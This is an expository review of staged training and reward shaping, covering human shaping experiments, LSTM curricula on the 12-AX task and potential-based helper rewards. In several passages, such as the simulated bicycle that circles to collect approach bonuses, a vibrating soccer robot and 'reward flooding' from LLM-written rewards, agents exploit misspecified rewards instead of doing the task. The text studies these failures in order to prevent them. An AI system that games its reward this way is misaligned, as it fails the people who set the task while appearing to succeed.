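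In Shimoff, Catania and Matthews (1981), *Uninstructed Human Responding*, students first had to press slowly to earn points. Some learned this through shaping, and others from a demonstration and written instructions. The experimenters then dropped the requirement without telling them. Shaped students usually sped up, while instructed students usually kept pressing slowly, even when they had encountered the new conditions. Podlesnik and Chase (2006), in *Sensitivity and Strength*, give the counts. Pressing responded to the change in 10 of 13 cases without instructions and in 8 of 20 cases with them. If the cases are independent, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time (Fisher's exact test), so the counts alone are modest evidence.

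Learners who respond to a change in rewards do not always benefit from doing so. In Shimoff and colleagues' experiment, the shaped students usually sped up on both the ratio and interval schedules. Pressing faster earned more on the ratio schedule, but generally not on the interval schedule, where students who did not speed up lost little and saved some effort.

Podlesnik and Chase tested whether instructed behaviour is harder to disrupt. Students solved simple addition problems for money, some with minimal instructions and some with a full description that included how fast to work. The researchers then played a television comedy of the student's choice beside the screen. The fully instructed students kept closer to their normal rate in 14 of 15 sessions. But the sessions came from only three matched pairs, and the instructions stayed on the screen throughout, so they may have acted as a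 constant reminder. The payment schedule never changed, so the experiment measured resistance to distraction. Podlesnik and Chase say it would take further work to show that this is the same as insensitivity to changed rewards.

Shaping does not always make people more responsive to rewards, and *Instructed Versus Shaped Human Verbal Behavior* (Catania, Matthews and Shimoff, 1982) shows why in an experiment on what people say about their own behaviour. Students pressed two buttons, usually with a ratio schedule on the left and an interval schedule on the right. They paused periodically to complete sentences such as "The way to earn points with the left button is to...". For some students, the experimenters shaped these guesses by rewarding answers that came closer and closer to "press fast" or "press slowly".

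The students then followed their shaped guesses when pressing, even when this didn't suit the schedules. A student whose guesses had been shaped towards slow pressing on the ratio button pressed it slowly and earned less as a result. When the experimenters simply told students what to write, the guesses had no consistent effect on pressing. It matters whether a trainer shapes an action or a statement about it. Here shaping produced the rigid behaviour because the students had learned a false description of the task and acted on it.

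College students are difficult subjects for this question. *Human free-operant performance varies with a concurrent task* notes that in many experiments their responding has varied a lot and been fairly insensitive to the reward schedule. Much of this may come from rules they bring with them or make up during the experiment.

Younger learners may have fewer such rules. In *Transient effects of acquisition history on generalization in a matching-to-sample task*, Michael and Bernstein (1991) used instructions, shaping or imitation to teach twelve preschool children to match pictures or objects that belonged together. Each child had to reach a fixed standard before the experimenters changed which matches were correct. This meets part of the condition from the two-action example, that a fair test of staging must start from equal performance. All twelve children learned the new matches, those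 taught by shaping slightly faster. Michael and Bernstein conclude that enough experience with the new consequences overcame any rigidity that instructions had caused, but they caution that this may be particular to young children.

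## A neural network taught a memory task in stages, then given new rules

Krueger and Dayan (2009), in *Flexible shaping*, taught a memory task to two neural networks with the same structure, one in stages and the other directly, and then changed the rules for both. An experimenter can't make this comparison with one child, who can't be trained from scratch twice. Krueger's thesis gives the details.

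### The 12-AX task

In the 12-AX task, the network sees one symbol at a time and answers each with L or R. R is correct only for an X straight after an A when the most recent number was 1, or for a Y straight after a B when the most recent number was 2. The first nine symbols in the example below come from *Multi-Timescale Memory Dynamics Extend Task Repertoire in a Reinforcement Learning Network*, and the last five show what changes after a 2.

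| Symbol | 1 | A | Z | B | Y | C | X | A | X | 2 | A | X | B | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | L | L | L | L | L | L | L | L | R | L | L | L | L | R |

The network therefore has to remember a letter for one step and a number for much longer. One to four pairs of letters follow each number. Krueger counts 25 numbers with their pairs, about 150 symbols, as one epoch of training. At the frequencies in the thesis, only about one correct answer in eight is R, so a network that always answered L would be right almost 90% of the time. Krueger considers the task learned only when the network makes no more than five errors in 30 consecutive epochs, or about 4,500 answers.

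Krueger used a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which stores information in memory blocks. Each block has gates that control when it takes in information, how long it keeps that information and when it passes it on. After each symbol, the training procedure compared the network's output with the correct answer and adjusted the weights to reduce the difference, rather than giving the network a reward.

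The network learned by error correction, so the experiment tests staged training but not staged rewards. The difference matters for persistence because a network that always answers L still gets evidence about R from error correction, but not from on-policy training. Krueger describes another model that learned similar tasks from reward, but the staging experiments all used error correction.

### Seven stages

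The first four stages taught the network to remember whether the last number was a 1 or a 2. It had to give one answer to every symbol after a 1 and the other answer to every symbol after a 2. Symbols that do not occur in the 12-AX task filled the gaps between numbers, and the longest gap grew from 12 symbols to 25, 40 and then 60. The gates needed some long gaps before they held a number firmly. But long gaps meant long runs of the same answer, which harmed learning, so Krueger lengthened the gaps gradually.

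In the fifth stage, the network had to answer R to whatever symbol followed an A, and in the sixth to whatever followed a B. The seventh stage was the full task. The plan teaches components separately and also tightens the criterion. It makes some earlier answers wrong, because R was always right for the symbol after an A in the fifth stage, but in the full task it is right only if that symbol is X and the last number was 1.

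### Separate memory for each part

Krueger expected the network to overwrite each part of the task while learning the next. To prevent this, Krueger gave the staged network a new memory block for each part and switched off the blocks it had already used. The four number stages shared one block, and the A and B stages had one each. For the full task, Krueger switched on all three blocks and a fourth, unused one, and let every weight change. The directly trained network also had four blocks, all with random starting weights.

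| Training | Mean epochs on the full task | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 186 | 162 |
| Staged, with a separate block for each part | 39 | 14 |
| Staged, with every block in use throughout | 235 | 227 |

The earlier stages took the equivalent of 74 epochs on average, so the staged network needed about 113 in total, compared with 186 for direct training. These averages exclude the roughly 5% of runs, both staged and direct, that failed to learn some stage within 500 epochs.

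Staging slowed learning when nothing protected the earlier parts, as the last row of the table shows. Extra capacity did not solve this. The unprotected network still needed 210 epochs with twice as many blocks, and did worse with four times as many.

The protected network also lost some of its earlier behaviour. Each time Krueger added a new block, the connections leading to the two answers went back to random values. At the start of the A stage, the network could therefore no longer give the answers it had just learned for the numbers. Staging preserved a useful block that could hold a number in memory, but the network had to relearn what to do with that memory.

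The advantage of staging grew with the length of the task. When up to 40 pairs could follow a number, direct training took 715 epochs on average. Each epoch was also about seven times longer, so direct training required roughly 750,000 symbols, compared with 28,000 for the standard task. The staged network needed fewer epochs for the longer task than for the standard one.

### What the stages left behind

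Both networks met the same strict standard on the full task but learned it differently. Krueger showed this by testing them on unfamiliar sequences, in some tests with learning explicitly switched off. When networks trained with at most four pairs after each number were tested on sequences of up to 40 pairs, errors rose much more steeply in the directly trained networks than in those trained in stages. The directly trained networks' errors increased with the distance from the last number, which suggests that they had not learned to hold a number for as long as necessary.

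Krueger also tried a simpler curriculum that only lengthened the sequences, without first teaching the parts separately. It did not bring the same improvement on unfamiliar lengths.

In another test, Krueger left two of the nine possible letter pairs out of training and then presented them. With A–Z and C–X missing, both kinds of network got roughly one in ten of the missing pairs wrong, but they made different mistakes. Directly trained networks often answered R to C–X, apparently because X is the second half of a target pair. Staged networks made this mistake less often, but sometimes answered R to A–Z, which the others got right. When Krueger instead left out B–Z and C–Y, the pattern was the same:

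| Missing pair | Staged network's errors | Directly trained network's errors |
|---|---|---|
| B–Z | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| C–Y | 3.4% | 11.4% |

Krueger attributes the difference to the stages on A and B, which made those letters prominent in the network's memory. The error on B–Z probably arose because a strong memory for B carried over from those stages, and the full task then linked it to R through the pair B–Y. R had also been the correct answer after every B in the sixth stage, but that answer could not have carried over directly, because Krueger had since reset the connections to the answers. These errors are small, but they are good evidence that staging can affect later behaviour even when two learners perform equally well on what they have practised. The single-parameter learner in the two-action example could not show such an effect.

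### Old symbols with new roles, and new symbols with old roles

Krueger changed the rules in two ways. In the reversal, the same symbols swapped roles, so A and B now served as the numbers had. R was correct for a 1 straight after an X if A had appeared more recently than B, and for a 2 straight after a Y if B had appeared more recently than A. In the shift, the task kept its structure but all the symbols were new, with 4 and 5 as the numbers and D–U and E–W as the target pairs.

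Each network alternated between the original task and one of the new ones, switching five times. The rules changed without warning when the network met the standard, or after 500 epochs if it did not. Both kinds of network now had eight memory blocks, and all eight stayed in use during the changes.

After the first reversal, about half of the staged runs and about 95% of the direct runs failed to relearn within 500 epochs. Both kinds of network improved over later reversals, but the staged networks still did better each time the reversed rules returned.

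Krueger and Dayan describe the staged network's internal representations as "more robust to task manipulations such as reversals". "Robust" here means that the network coped better with the new rules. Its success is evidence against the old behaviour persisting, because a network that has learned the reversed task has given up its old answers. The failed runs do not clearly show persistence either, because Krueger plots the number of errors, and a network that makes many errors may still be following the old rules or may be following something between the old rules and the new ones.

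The staged networks also had an advantage that has little to do with staging. Before training on either full task, they had trained on the components of both the original and the reversed task, while the direct networks had no training on the reversed rules until the first reversal. This may explain some of the gap between 50% and 95%. A fairer test would give the direct networks equal training on the reversed task, or stage only the original one.

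Clearer evidence that something persisted comes from when the original rules were brought back. Errors then usually fell very quickly at first, even though the network had spent up to 500 epochs on incompatible rules. This is the faster relearning described in the first section as a form of persistence.

Shifts to new symbols caused much less trouble. On each of the last two shifts, the staged networks' median learning time was 1 epoch, compared with 14 and 16 for the direct networks. New symbols enter the networks through their own connections, so the networks can learn them without first undoing what they know about the old ones. By the last two shifts, however, the networks had already trained on both sets of symbols, so these medians partly measure how well they retained the answers for one set while training on the other. The staged networks probably did well both because their memory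 blocks suited the shared structure and because they forgot less, but the medians cannot separate these explanations.

### Adding memory when errors jump

In these experiments, Krueger decided when to give the network a new block, which requires someone to know when the task has changed. Pigeons aren't told when a task changes, so Krueger also tested an automatic version in which a sudden rise in errors triggers the new block.

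The network keeps a running success rate over its last 300 answers. Recent answers count more, with an answer given i symbols ago weighted in proportion to e^(−0.01i). A new block becomes available once this rate has risen above 99% and then fallen below 90%. Starting from a perfect record, ten wrong answers in a row are enough. If the network gets one answer in five wrong after a change, the drop takes about 65 symbols, which is less than half an epoch. The new block then learns at the normal rate, while the older blocks keep working but learn 20 times more slowly.

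With this mechanism, networks added 3.3 blocks on average and needed at least three. Staged training took 173 epochs in total, including 87 on the full task. That is many more than the 113 needed when blocks were added by hand, and only slightly fewer than direct training needed. The automatic version handled reversals better than the manual one because it could keep adding blocks after each change, which kept the two sets of rules separate.

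A model of extinction and renewal by Redish and colleagues (2007), which Krueger cites as a precedent, uses a similar idea. When reward falls suddenly, the learner in their model creates new states for the new circumstances. The old learning remains, much as in the view that extinction is further learning.

The trigger works in the 12-AX task because a trained network makes almost no errors, so any jump in errors stands out. It would work poorly for the pigeon that earned food once in 900 pecks, because almost all of its pecks already went unrewarded. Krueger accepts that a general version would need to estimate how much error is normal for a task. Without that estimate, how long the old behaviour lasted would depend on how noisy the old task had been.

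### Sequences of smells

*Shaping Sequence Attractor Schema in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Chu, Hong and colleagues, 2025) extends the result on new symbols. It models an experiment in which rats learned which smells in a sequence signalled a reward. The network first learned to identify 16 smells and predict which ones came with a reward. It was then given the same smells in four sequences of six, where a smell's position could change whether it signalled a reward. Finally, it was given five more problems with the same structure but new smells. The network predicted rewards but did not receive any. Chu and colleagues trained it by error correction, as Krueger had.

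The network needed fewer trials to learn each successive problem. Chu and colleagues explain this by its attractors, which are patterns of activity that the network returns to after a small disturbance. The first stage produced 16 separate attractors, one for each smell. In the second stage, these moved and became linked into sequences. As training moved on to new problems, sequences with a similar structure merged into a shared path, and the network could attach new smells to it. Psychologists call this kind of reusable knowledge about the order of events a schema.

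A network that had gone through the first stage learned the sequences in fewer trials than one that had not, even counting the first-stage trials, which supports staging as a way to learn faster. The quicker learning of later problems is weaker evidence for staging, since practice on several problems with the same structure may be enough to produce it. Krueger's direct networks also got better at shifts without any staging. The moving attractors suggest that the network reorganised its early learning instead of storing it unchanged, but Chu and colleagues measured how quickly it learned the next problem, which does not show how well it would still do on the first.

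A badly chosen early stage can do lasting damage. In *Structured experience shapes strategy learning and neural dynamics*, Bowler, Azhar and colleagues (2025) compared networks and mice on a task with two puffs of the same odour, each lasting two or five seconds. The correct response was to lick after the second puff if the two differed in length, and not to lick if both were short. Some networks trained for 300 blocks of four trials on different-length pairs only, then for 700 blocks on the full task. Others trained on the full task for all 1,000 blocks.

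The staged networks solved the task without errors, while the others tended to respond too early after a long first puff. After the first stage, the staged networks also responded to two short puffs, which was wrong in the full task, so further training had to suppress that response. This required only a small change, because the networks had learned to track time separately from deciding whether to respond. But when early training was poorly structured, both networks and mice developed rigid strategies and kept making the same errors. Bowler and colleagues also found that remedial training left networks with the simpler kind of solution that failed on unfamiliar stimuli. Staging can therefore make a learner more flexible or more rigid, depending on what the early stages teach.

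### When only a perfect run earns reward

Error correction gives a learner feedback after every answer, but reward may be much rarer. In *Why Do Animals Need Shaping?*, Lee, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe (2024) analyse a learner that makes T two-way choices in each episode and changes its weights only if all T are correct. An untrained learner gets each choice right half the time, so with eight choices it earns a reward in one episode out of 256.

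To see how this affects learning time, let R measure how closely the learner's weights match the correct ones, from 0 for no match to 1 for a perfect one. Early in training, the probability of a correct choice is about 1/2 + R/π. Each useful update requires the other choices to be right as well, so R grows at a rate proportional to (1/2 + R/π)^(T−1). The time to gain a little more R is the inverse of this rate, and adding up these times from R = 0 gives

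learning time ∝ 2^(T−2)/(T−2).

This comes to about 11 for eight choices and 102 for twelve, so four more choices make learning take nearly ten times as long. The learner spends almost all of that time near the start, when it hardly ever succeeds.

In the full task, the correct choice depends on a weighted mixture of several components. A directly trained learner has to find the components and the mixture at the same time. For two components, Lee and colleagues show that this multiplies the learning time by

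1/[(V₁V₁\*)² + (V₂V₂\*)²],

where V₁ and V₂ are the weights that the learner starts with and V₁\* and V₂\* are the correct ones. The squares of each pair of weights add up to 1. If the correct weights are equal and the learner happens to start with them, each product is 0.5 and the multiplier is 2. Learning the two components separately also takes twice as long as learning one, so staging gains nothing.

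If the learner starts with a poor mixture, so that the two products add up to only 0.25, the multiplier is between 16 and 32. Pre-training on the components still takes only 2 × 2^(T−2), plus a term P₀^(2−T) for learning the mixture, where P₀ is the probability of a correct choice when the learner first meets the full task. With eight choices, P₀ is about 0.58. Leaving constants aside, pre-training then takes 128 + 26 = 154 units, and direct training takes between 1,024 and 2,048. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, too, staging helped most when there were many choices and the starting mixture was poor. Staging also helped when they added noise to the updates of the mixture, and in one example it let the learner succeed where direct training failed.

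Pre-training does not remove the exponential growth, because each component still requires T correct choices in a row. Training on shorter pieces can help. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies long computations in which each step depends only on the current state and the next input. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 40 steps without error only 1.5% of the time, but completes five steps 59% of the time. The paper proves that a learner that trains on short blocks and then joins them needs reasonable initial success only on those blocks, even if the final reward depends on the whole computation.

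Lee and colleagues explain how fast a behaviour is learned, but they did not study a change of reward. Under their update rule, the behaviour would stay as it was if reward stopped, as in the two-action example, and staging would matter only through the weights it left behind. A reversal would be far harder to learn than in that example. A learner that had been right on each choice 99% of the time would get all eight right after the reversal with probability 0.01^8, or once in 10^16 episodes. Their model also gives each component its own network, a separation that Krueger had to add, so training on one component cannot erase another.

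Earlier stages can still have a lasting effect when training uses reward, if more than one behaviour is stable. *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (Vastola, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that chooses a number and earns reward for landing near a target. If the reward rises smoothly from far away, staging hardly matters. If only choices close to the target earn reward, learning time grows roughly as e^(d²/2)/d², where d is the starting distance divided by the effective width of the target. Increasing d from 4 to 6 makes learning roughly 9,000 times slower.

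Vastola and colleagues then add a cost for effort, which grows as the chosen number moves away from zero. The agent can now settle either near the target or near zero, and small changes to its policy lower its net reward in either place. An agent that starts near zero and trains directly on a narrow target gets stuck there. If the agent explores widely at first, which has the same effect as a wider target, staying near zero is no longer stable. The agent then moves towards the target and stays there when exploration narrows again. If exploration narrows too early, the agent returns to zero.

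Two agents that are still learning under the same final reward can therefore keep behaving differently because of their earlier training stages. The model is very simple, with one action per episode and no memory, and it describes average behaviour. But it shows how staging could produce behaviour that persists despite more training under the same reward. However, if the penalty for effort later rises far enough, the solution near the target disappears, and the agent drifts back to zero whatever its training history.

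## A simulated bicycle and the removal of helper rewards

In Vastola and colleagues' model, earlier training stages determined which of two stable behaviours an agent settled into. A helper reward can cause problems more directly, because it may change which behaviour earns the most reward while it is in place. The best-known example is a simulated bicycle.

### Driving in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then to drive it to a goal. According to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024), the goal was 1,000 metres from the start, and one neural network kept the bicycle upright while another steered. An untrained agent would almost never reach the goal by chance, so Randløv and Alstrøm added a helper reward for driving towards it.

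In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes their account of what went wrong. They had rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but had not punished it for driving away, so it drove in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

Suppose the bonus was proportional to the distance gained towards the goal. On a circle with a radius of 30 metres, the bicycle gets 60 metres closer to the goal during half of each lap and 60 metres further away during the other half. If it is rewarded for getting closer but not penalised for moving away, 17 laps earn a larger bonus than the whole journey to the goal. The fix is therefore to penalise driving away from the goal as much as driving towards it is rewarded.

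Later accounts of the experiment differ on what caused the circling. Parr (2024), in the university lecture *Shaping*, attributes it to an accumulating reward for balance, but in the passage Klassen quotes, the cause is the reward for approach. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar failure. A soccer-playing robot that earned a helper reward for touching the ball learned to stand beside it and vibrate.

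Both agents were doing what earned the most reward at the time, so neither was persisting in an outdated behaviour. But if the trainer then removed the helper reward, the agent would have to unlearn the circling or vibrating before it could do the real task.

### A helper reward that cancels out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which helper rewards avoid this problem. The trainer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which usually estimates how close the state is to the goal. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the helper reward

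F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes a reward k steps away count γ^k times as much as an immediate one. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that a helper reward of this form leaves the set of best policies unchanged, even if the trainer chooses Φ badly.

A loop of three states with potentials of 0, 5 and 10 shows why. The agent moves from 0 to 5 to 10, then back to 0.

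| Move | Bonus for approach alone | Potential-based, γ = 1 | Potential-based, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom to middle | 5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Middle to top | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Top to bottom | 0 | −10 | −10 |

The approach bonus totals 10 per lap, whereas the potential-based reward totals zero when γ = 1. With γ = 0.9, the three potential-based rewards in a lap add up to −1.5 before discounting. Discounting gives later rewards less weight, and the total from the bottom state is 4.5 + 0.9 × 4 − 0.81 × 10 = 0.

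The same cancellation happens on any route. Over T steps, the discounted helper rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so they cancel. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows, which leaves −Φ(s₀). The agent cannot change where it started, so this total is the same for every policy. For example, an agent that starts in the middle state, whose potential is 5, and circles forever collects helper rewards with a discounted total of −5.

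Now suppose the agent can also leave the loop from the top state and earn 20 at a goal, with γ = 0.9. From the bottom, going straight to the goal is worth 0.81 × 20 = 16.2. The approach bonus raises this to 25.7 but makes endless circling worth 35.1, so the agent does best by never leaving. With the potential-based reward and a potential of zero at the goal, going to the goal is worth 16.2 and circling is worth 0, the same as with no helper reward.

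The zero at the goal matters because the term γ^T Φ(s_T) remains when an episode ends, and the agent can influence where and when that happens. Suppose an episode lasts two steps, γ is 1, and the real task gives a reward of 3 for staying in the bottom state. An agent that climbs to the top instead collects 10 in helper rewards, and the episode ends before it loses any of them. Forbes and colleagues credit Grześ (2017) with the usual remedy of counting the potential as zero whenever an episode ends. The climb then earns 5 on the first step and −5 on the second, so staying at the bottom is best again.

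Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that for every helper reward that is not potential-based, there is some environment in which it changes the best policy. Bahrpeyma (2026), in a review of the field titled *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns that such rewards can still be harmless in a particular environment. The potential-based form is the only one that is safe without knowing anything about the environment, apart from trivial changes such as multiplying all rewards by a positive constant.

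### What happens when the helper reward stops

Let Q(s, a) be the true value of taking action a in state s, meaning the discounted reward that the agent can expect if it acts as well as possible afterwards. This value satisfies the Bellman equation, in which E denotes the average over possible next states, R is the real reward, and the maximum is over the next action a′:

Q(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q(s′, a′)].

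Klassen's version of the proof subtracts Φ(s) from both sides, then adds and subtracts γΦ(s′) on the right:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max(Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

This is the Bellman equation for the task with the helper reward, with Q − Φ in place of Q. The true values with the helper reward are therefore Q(s, a) − Φ(s). When the trainer removes the helper reward, the value of every action in state s rises by the same amount, Φ(s). The order of the actions doesn't change, so a policy that was best before the removal is still best afterwards. Klassen notes that the same shift applies to the values of any policy, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal.

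The shift also cancels for policy-gradient learners like the one in the two-action example, because Φ(s) appears both in an action's value and in the average they compare it with. If such a learner had exact values, adding or removing the helper reward would not change its expected update. The reward can therefore speed up learning only while the value estimates are still inexact.

A learner that stores action values must still correct them after the rewards change. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two Q-learners, which keep a table of action values and update it from experience. One receives a potential-based reward, while the other receives none but starts with the potential Φ(s) added to each of its values. Given the same experiences, both tables change by the same amounts, so they always differ by Φ(s). If the agents choose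 actions by comparing values within a state, as most do, they also behave identically.

So a trainer who stops the helper reward can add Φ(s) to each of the learner's value estimates, and the learner will continue as if the helper reward had never been used. If the trainer doesn't, each estimate starts out wrong by Φ(s), even after full training with the helper reward. Suppose the agent in the loop with a goal worth 20 can also turn back from the middle state to the bottom. The table shows the agent's values after full training with the helper reward, and the values it should have once that reward stops.

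| State and action | Stored value | Correct value after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom: forward | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| Middle: forward | 13 | 18 |
| Middle: back | 9.58 | 14.58 |
| Top: to the goal | 10 | 20 |
| Top: drop to the bottom | 4.58 | 14.58 |

Suppose the learner always takes the action with the highest stored value, and each update replaces the old estimate completely. On its first trip without the helper reward, it moves forward from the middle and changes the value of going forward to 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the top state's stored value is still too low. It then reaches the goal and corrects the top state's value to 20. On the second trip, it turns back at the middle because the stored value of turning back, 9.58, is higher than the 9 for going forward. Turning back lowers that action's value to 7.76, so the learner goes forward on its next attempt and makes no further detours.

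With a step size of 0.1, the same learner never turns back, even while its estimates are wrong. Its estimated value of moving forward from the middle dips from 13 to about 12.1 and then rises, taking 36 trips to come within 1 of the correct value. Whether removing the helper rewards disrupts a behaviour can therefore depend on how fast the learner updates, even when the best policy never changes.

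The theorem does not cover this period of correction, which may be more disruptive in a neural network, where states share weights. Bahrpeyma describes a 2025 experiment in which Müller and Kudenko added a constant to the potential. This measurably affected how well the helper reward worked for neural networks, although in theory it should not matter.

The best policy can also take a very long time to find. Klassen points out that if Φ(s) equals the best achievable value from each state, all the best remaining values are zero and learning is easy. Ng, Harada and Russell approximated this in a grid world by estimating the number of steps left to the goal, and report substantial reductions in learning time. A poor potential can slow learning. Wiewiora warns that a learner whose starting values are too low may take exponentially long to reach a goal even once. Parr calls the damage limited because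 the best policy remains the same, but a trainer may still run out of time before the learner finds it.

### Potentials that change during training

Trainers often revise a potential as they learn more about the task. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) showed how to do so safely, according to Bahrpeyma. If Φₖ is the version in force when the agent leaves a state, and Φₖ₊₁ the version in force when it arrives at the next, the helper reward must be

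γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s).

The same Φₖ₊₁(s′) is then subtracted when the agent leaves s′, so the terms still cancel. Suppose instead that the agent enters a state with a potential of 5, and the trainer raises that potential to 10 before the agent leaves. With γ = 1, the agent gains only 5 for entering the state but loses 10 for leaving it.

The rule also applies to removal, because switching off the reward sets every potential to zero. If this happens mid-episode, the final step should subtract Φₖ(s) from the agent's reward, where s is the state it is leaving. Otherwise the agent keeps credit for progress it might later undo. Stopping between episodes avoids the problem if each episode ends with a potential of zero. Fading the potential to zero is also safe if each helper reward is calculated with the correct versions of the potential.

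Many learners reuse stored experience, which makes it harder to keep the reward terms consistent. If a trainer updates the arrival term of a stored reward but not the departure term, the two no longer cancel. The trainer can instead recalculate both terms with the current potential. As Bahrpeyma explains, the learner then faces a series of slightly different tasks with the same best policies, but nobody has proved how well a neural network learns from such a series.

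*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) takes this second approach. A small model that processes images and text compares pairs of images from a simulated robot task and judges which is closer to the goal. A network learns a potential from these judgements, and the learner recalculates its stored rewards whenever the potential changes. Müller and Kudenko set the potential to zero in terminal states and keep it below 0.9 elsewhere. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, so the final step always earns at least 0.1 after shaping subtracts the previous state's potential. The theorem does not require this cap, but without it the step into the goal could earn a negative reward, which might discourage a learner with inexact estimates from reaching the goal.

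### Bonuses for curiosity

Another common helper reward is the curiosity bonus, given when the agent reaches a state that is new to it or that it predicts poorly. These bonuses depend on the agent's whole history, so Φ(s) cannot describe them, and they can change which policy is best. Forbes and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent in a simulated maze got stuck watching a screen of random flashing images, which it could never learn to predict.

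Forbes and colleagues convert such bonuses so that they cancel out over an episode. In their simplest method, the agent receives its bonuses as usual and pays back the total at the end of the episode. If γ is 1 and three steps earn bonuses of 2, 1 and 1, the converted rewards are 2, 1 and −3. A more general version spreads the repayments over the episode. The agent must repay each bonus in full before the episode ends, but never before receiving it. In two small grid worlds, these methods prevented agents from settling on a worse policy, and some versions also sped up training.

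The proof assumes that a bonus never depends on what the agent does later. This excludes most bonuses for "empowerment", which reward an agent for keeping its options open. Bahrpeyma describes a 2025 method from some of the same researchers that drops the assumption. The method uses the agent's value estimates to adjust the bonus so that no inferior action scores highest. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, it kept the benefit of curiosity, while the earlier corrections did no better than training without a bonus. But its guarantee holds only if training settles on a stable policy, and a trainer can't know in advance whether it will.

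### Helper rewards written by language models

Two well-known systems, Eureka and Text2Reward, use language models to write reward functions as code and refine the code based on training results. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) points out that neither system restricts the code to the potential-based form, so the theorem does not guarantee that a badly written reward will leave the optimal policy unchanged.

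In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) say the same of the rewards that a small language model wrote for agents in their grid-world experiments. They found two main kinds of failure. In the first, which they call reward flooding, the agent accumulates small bonuses without completing the task, as happened with the bicycle. In the second, the language model misinterprets the information available to its code.

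In a grid world with lava, agents succeeded 64% of the time with no helper reward and 38% with one that the model wrote in a single attempt. On a harder task, finding a key and opening a door, they succeeded 2.3% of the time with no helper reward and 97.6% when the model could revise its code up to three times after short trial runs. Much of this gain may have come from better instructions, because the revising model also received descriptions of common failures. When Wang and colleagues gave the same guidance to models that wrote the reward only once, none of six comparisons showed a statistically reliable benefit from revision.

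Wang and colleagues measured success over the last 100 training episodes, while the helper rewards were still in place, so the scores don't show how the agents would behave if training continued without those rewards. Removing the rewards could change which policy is best, because they lack the guarantee that would rule this out.

Hounwanou and colleagues propose a safer role for the language model, in which it scores the agent's progress and the score serves as the potential. They tested this in a task with three states and four possible policies. The best policy stayed the same under all four potentials they tried, including a deliberately misleading one with values 10 to 20 times the size of the real reward.

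Their method needs two corrections before the guarantee holds in general. When they set every potential to 1, the value of the best policy fell from 0.9 to 0.71. That equals 0.9 − 1 + 0.81, so the final state kept its potential, discounted to 0.81. This did no harm in their tests, but with a final potential of −10 and zero elsewhere, never finishing the task would have been better than finishing it.

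The other problem arises when the agent completes one subgoal and starts the next. The formula scores the states before and after a move against the old subgoal, but the next move starts from a score against the new one. If the agent finishes a subgoal with a score near 1 and begins the next near 0, the terms do not cancel and the agent keeps the difference. Scoring the state after the move against the new subgoal would fix this. The three-state test had no subgoals, so it could not reveal the error.

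## Robots trained on rewards that change in stages

Potential-based helper rewards leave the best policy unchanged, but robotics teams often add terms because they want a different policy. A robot arm that jerks a cube across a table may damage itself, so its trainers subtract reward for jerky movement and effort. They intend these deductions to be permanent. But early in training, the arm can't yet move the cube, and the easiest way to avoid the deductions is to stand still.

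### Task first, smoothness later

Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, split the reward into a base part, for progress on the task, and an auxiliary part, for how the robot moves. The robot receives

r = (1 − w)·base + w·auxiliary.

The robot first trains on the task alone, with w = 0. In a second phase, w rises to a target weight and stays there, and the robot keeps learning throughout.

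The order in which rewards are introduced can matter, as a hypothetical robot illustrates. Each step spent doing the task earns a base reward of 1 and an auxiliary reward of −0.6 for effort. Moving randomly takes the same effort but earns no base reward, and standing still earns 0 on both.

| Weight w | Doing the task | Moving at random | Standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.6 | −0.15 | 0 |
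| 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 0.75 | −0.2 | −0.45 | 0 |

At a weight of 0.25, doing the task is clearly best. But an untrained robot starts by moving at random, so it can immediately increase its reward by moving less, and may then never discover the task. A robot that already knows the task would lose reward by stopping. The earlier stage therefore determines which behaviour the robot settles into, as in Vastola and colleagues' model.

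Freitag and colleagues tried several rules for when to begin the second phase. Their two learning methods, SAC and TD3, both train a policy network to choose actions and critic networks to estimate the value of those actions. One rule starts the second phase once the critics' estimate for the policy's own actions stays above a threshold. Another starts it when the average base reward reaches 0.5 out of a maximum of 1. Both thresholds need adjusting for each task, so the researchers preferred a third rule, based on when the base reward levels off. This rule fits a line to recent base rewards, giving less weight to outliers, and starts the second phase when the slope falls below 0.001. Because rewards are also flat before the robot has learned anything, the rule further requires the base reward to exceed 1.5 times what random actions earned.

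The weight then rises gradually, in the main experiments over 200,000 steps. With a target of 0.25, w is 0.125 halfway through.

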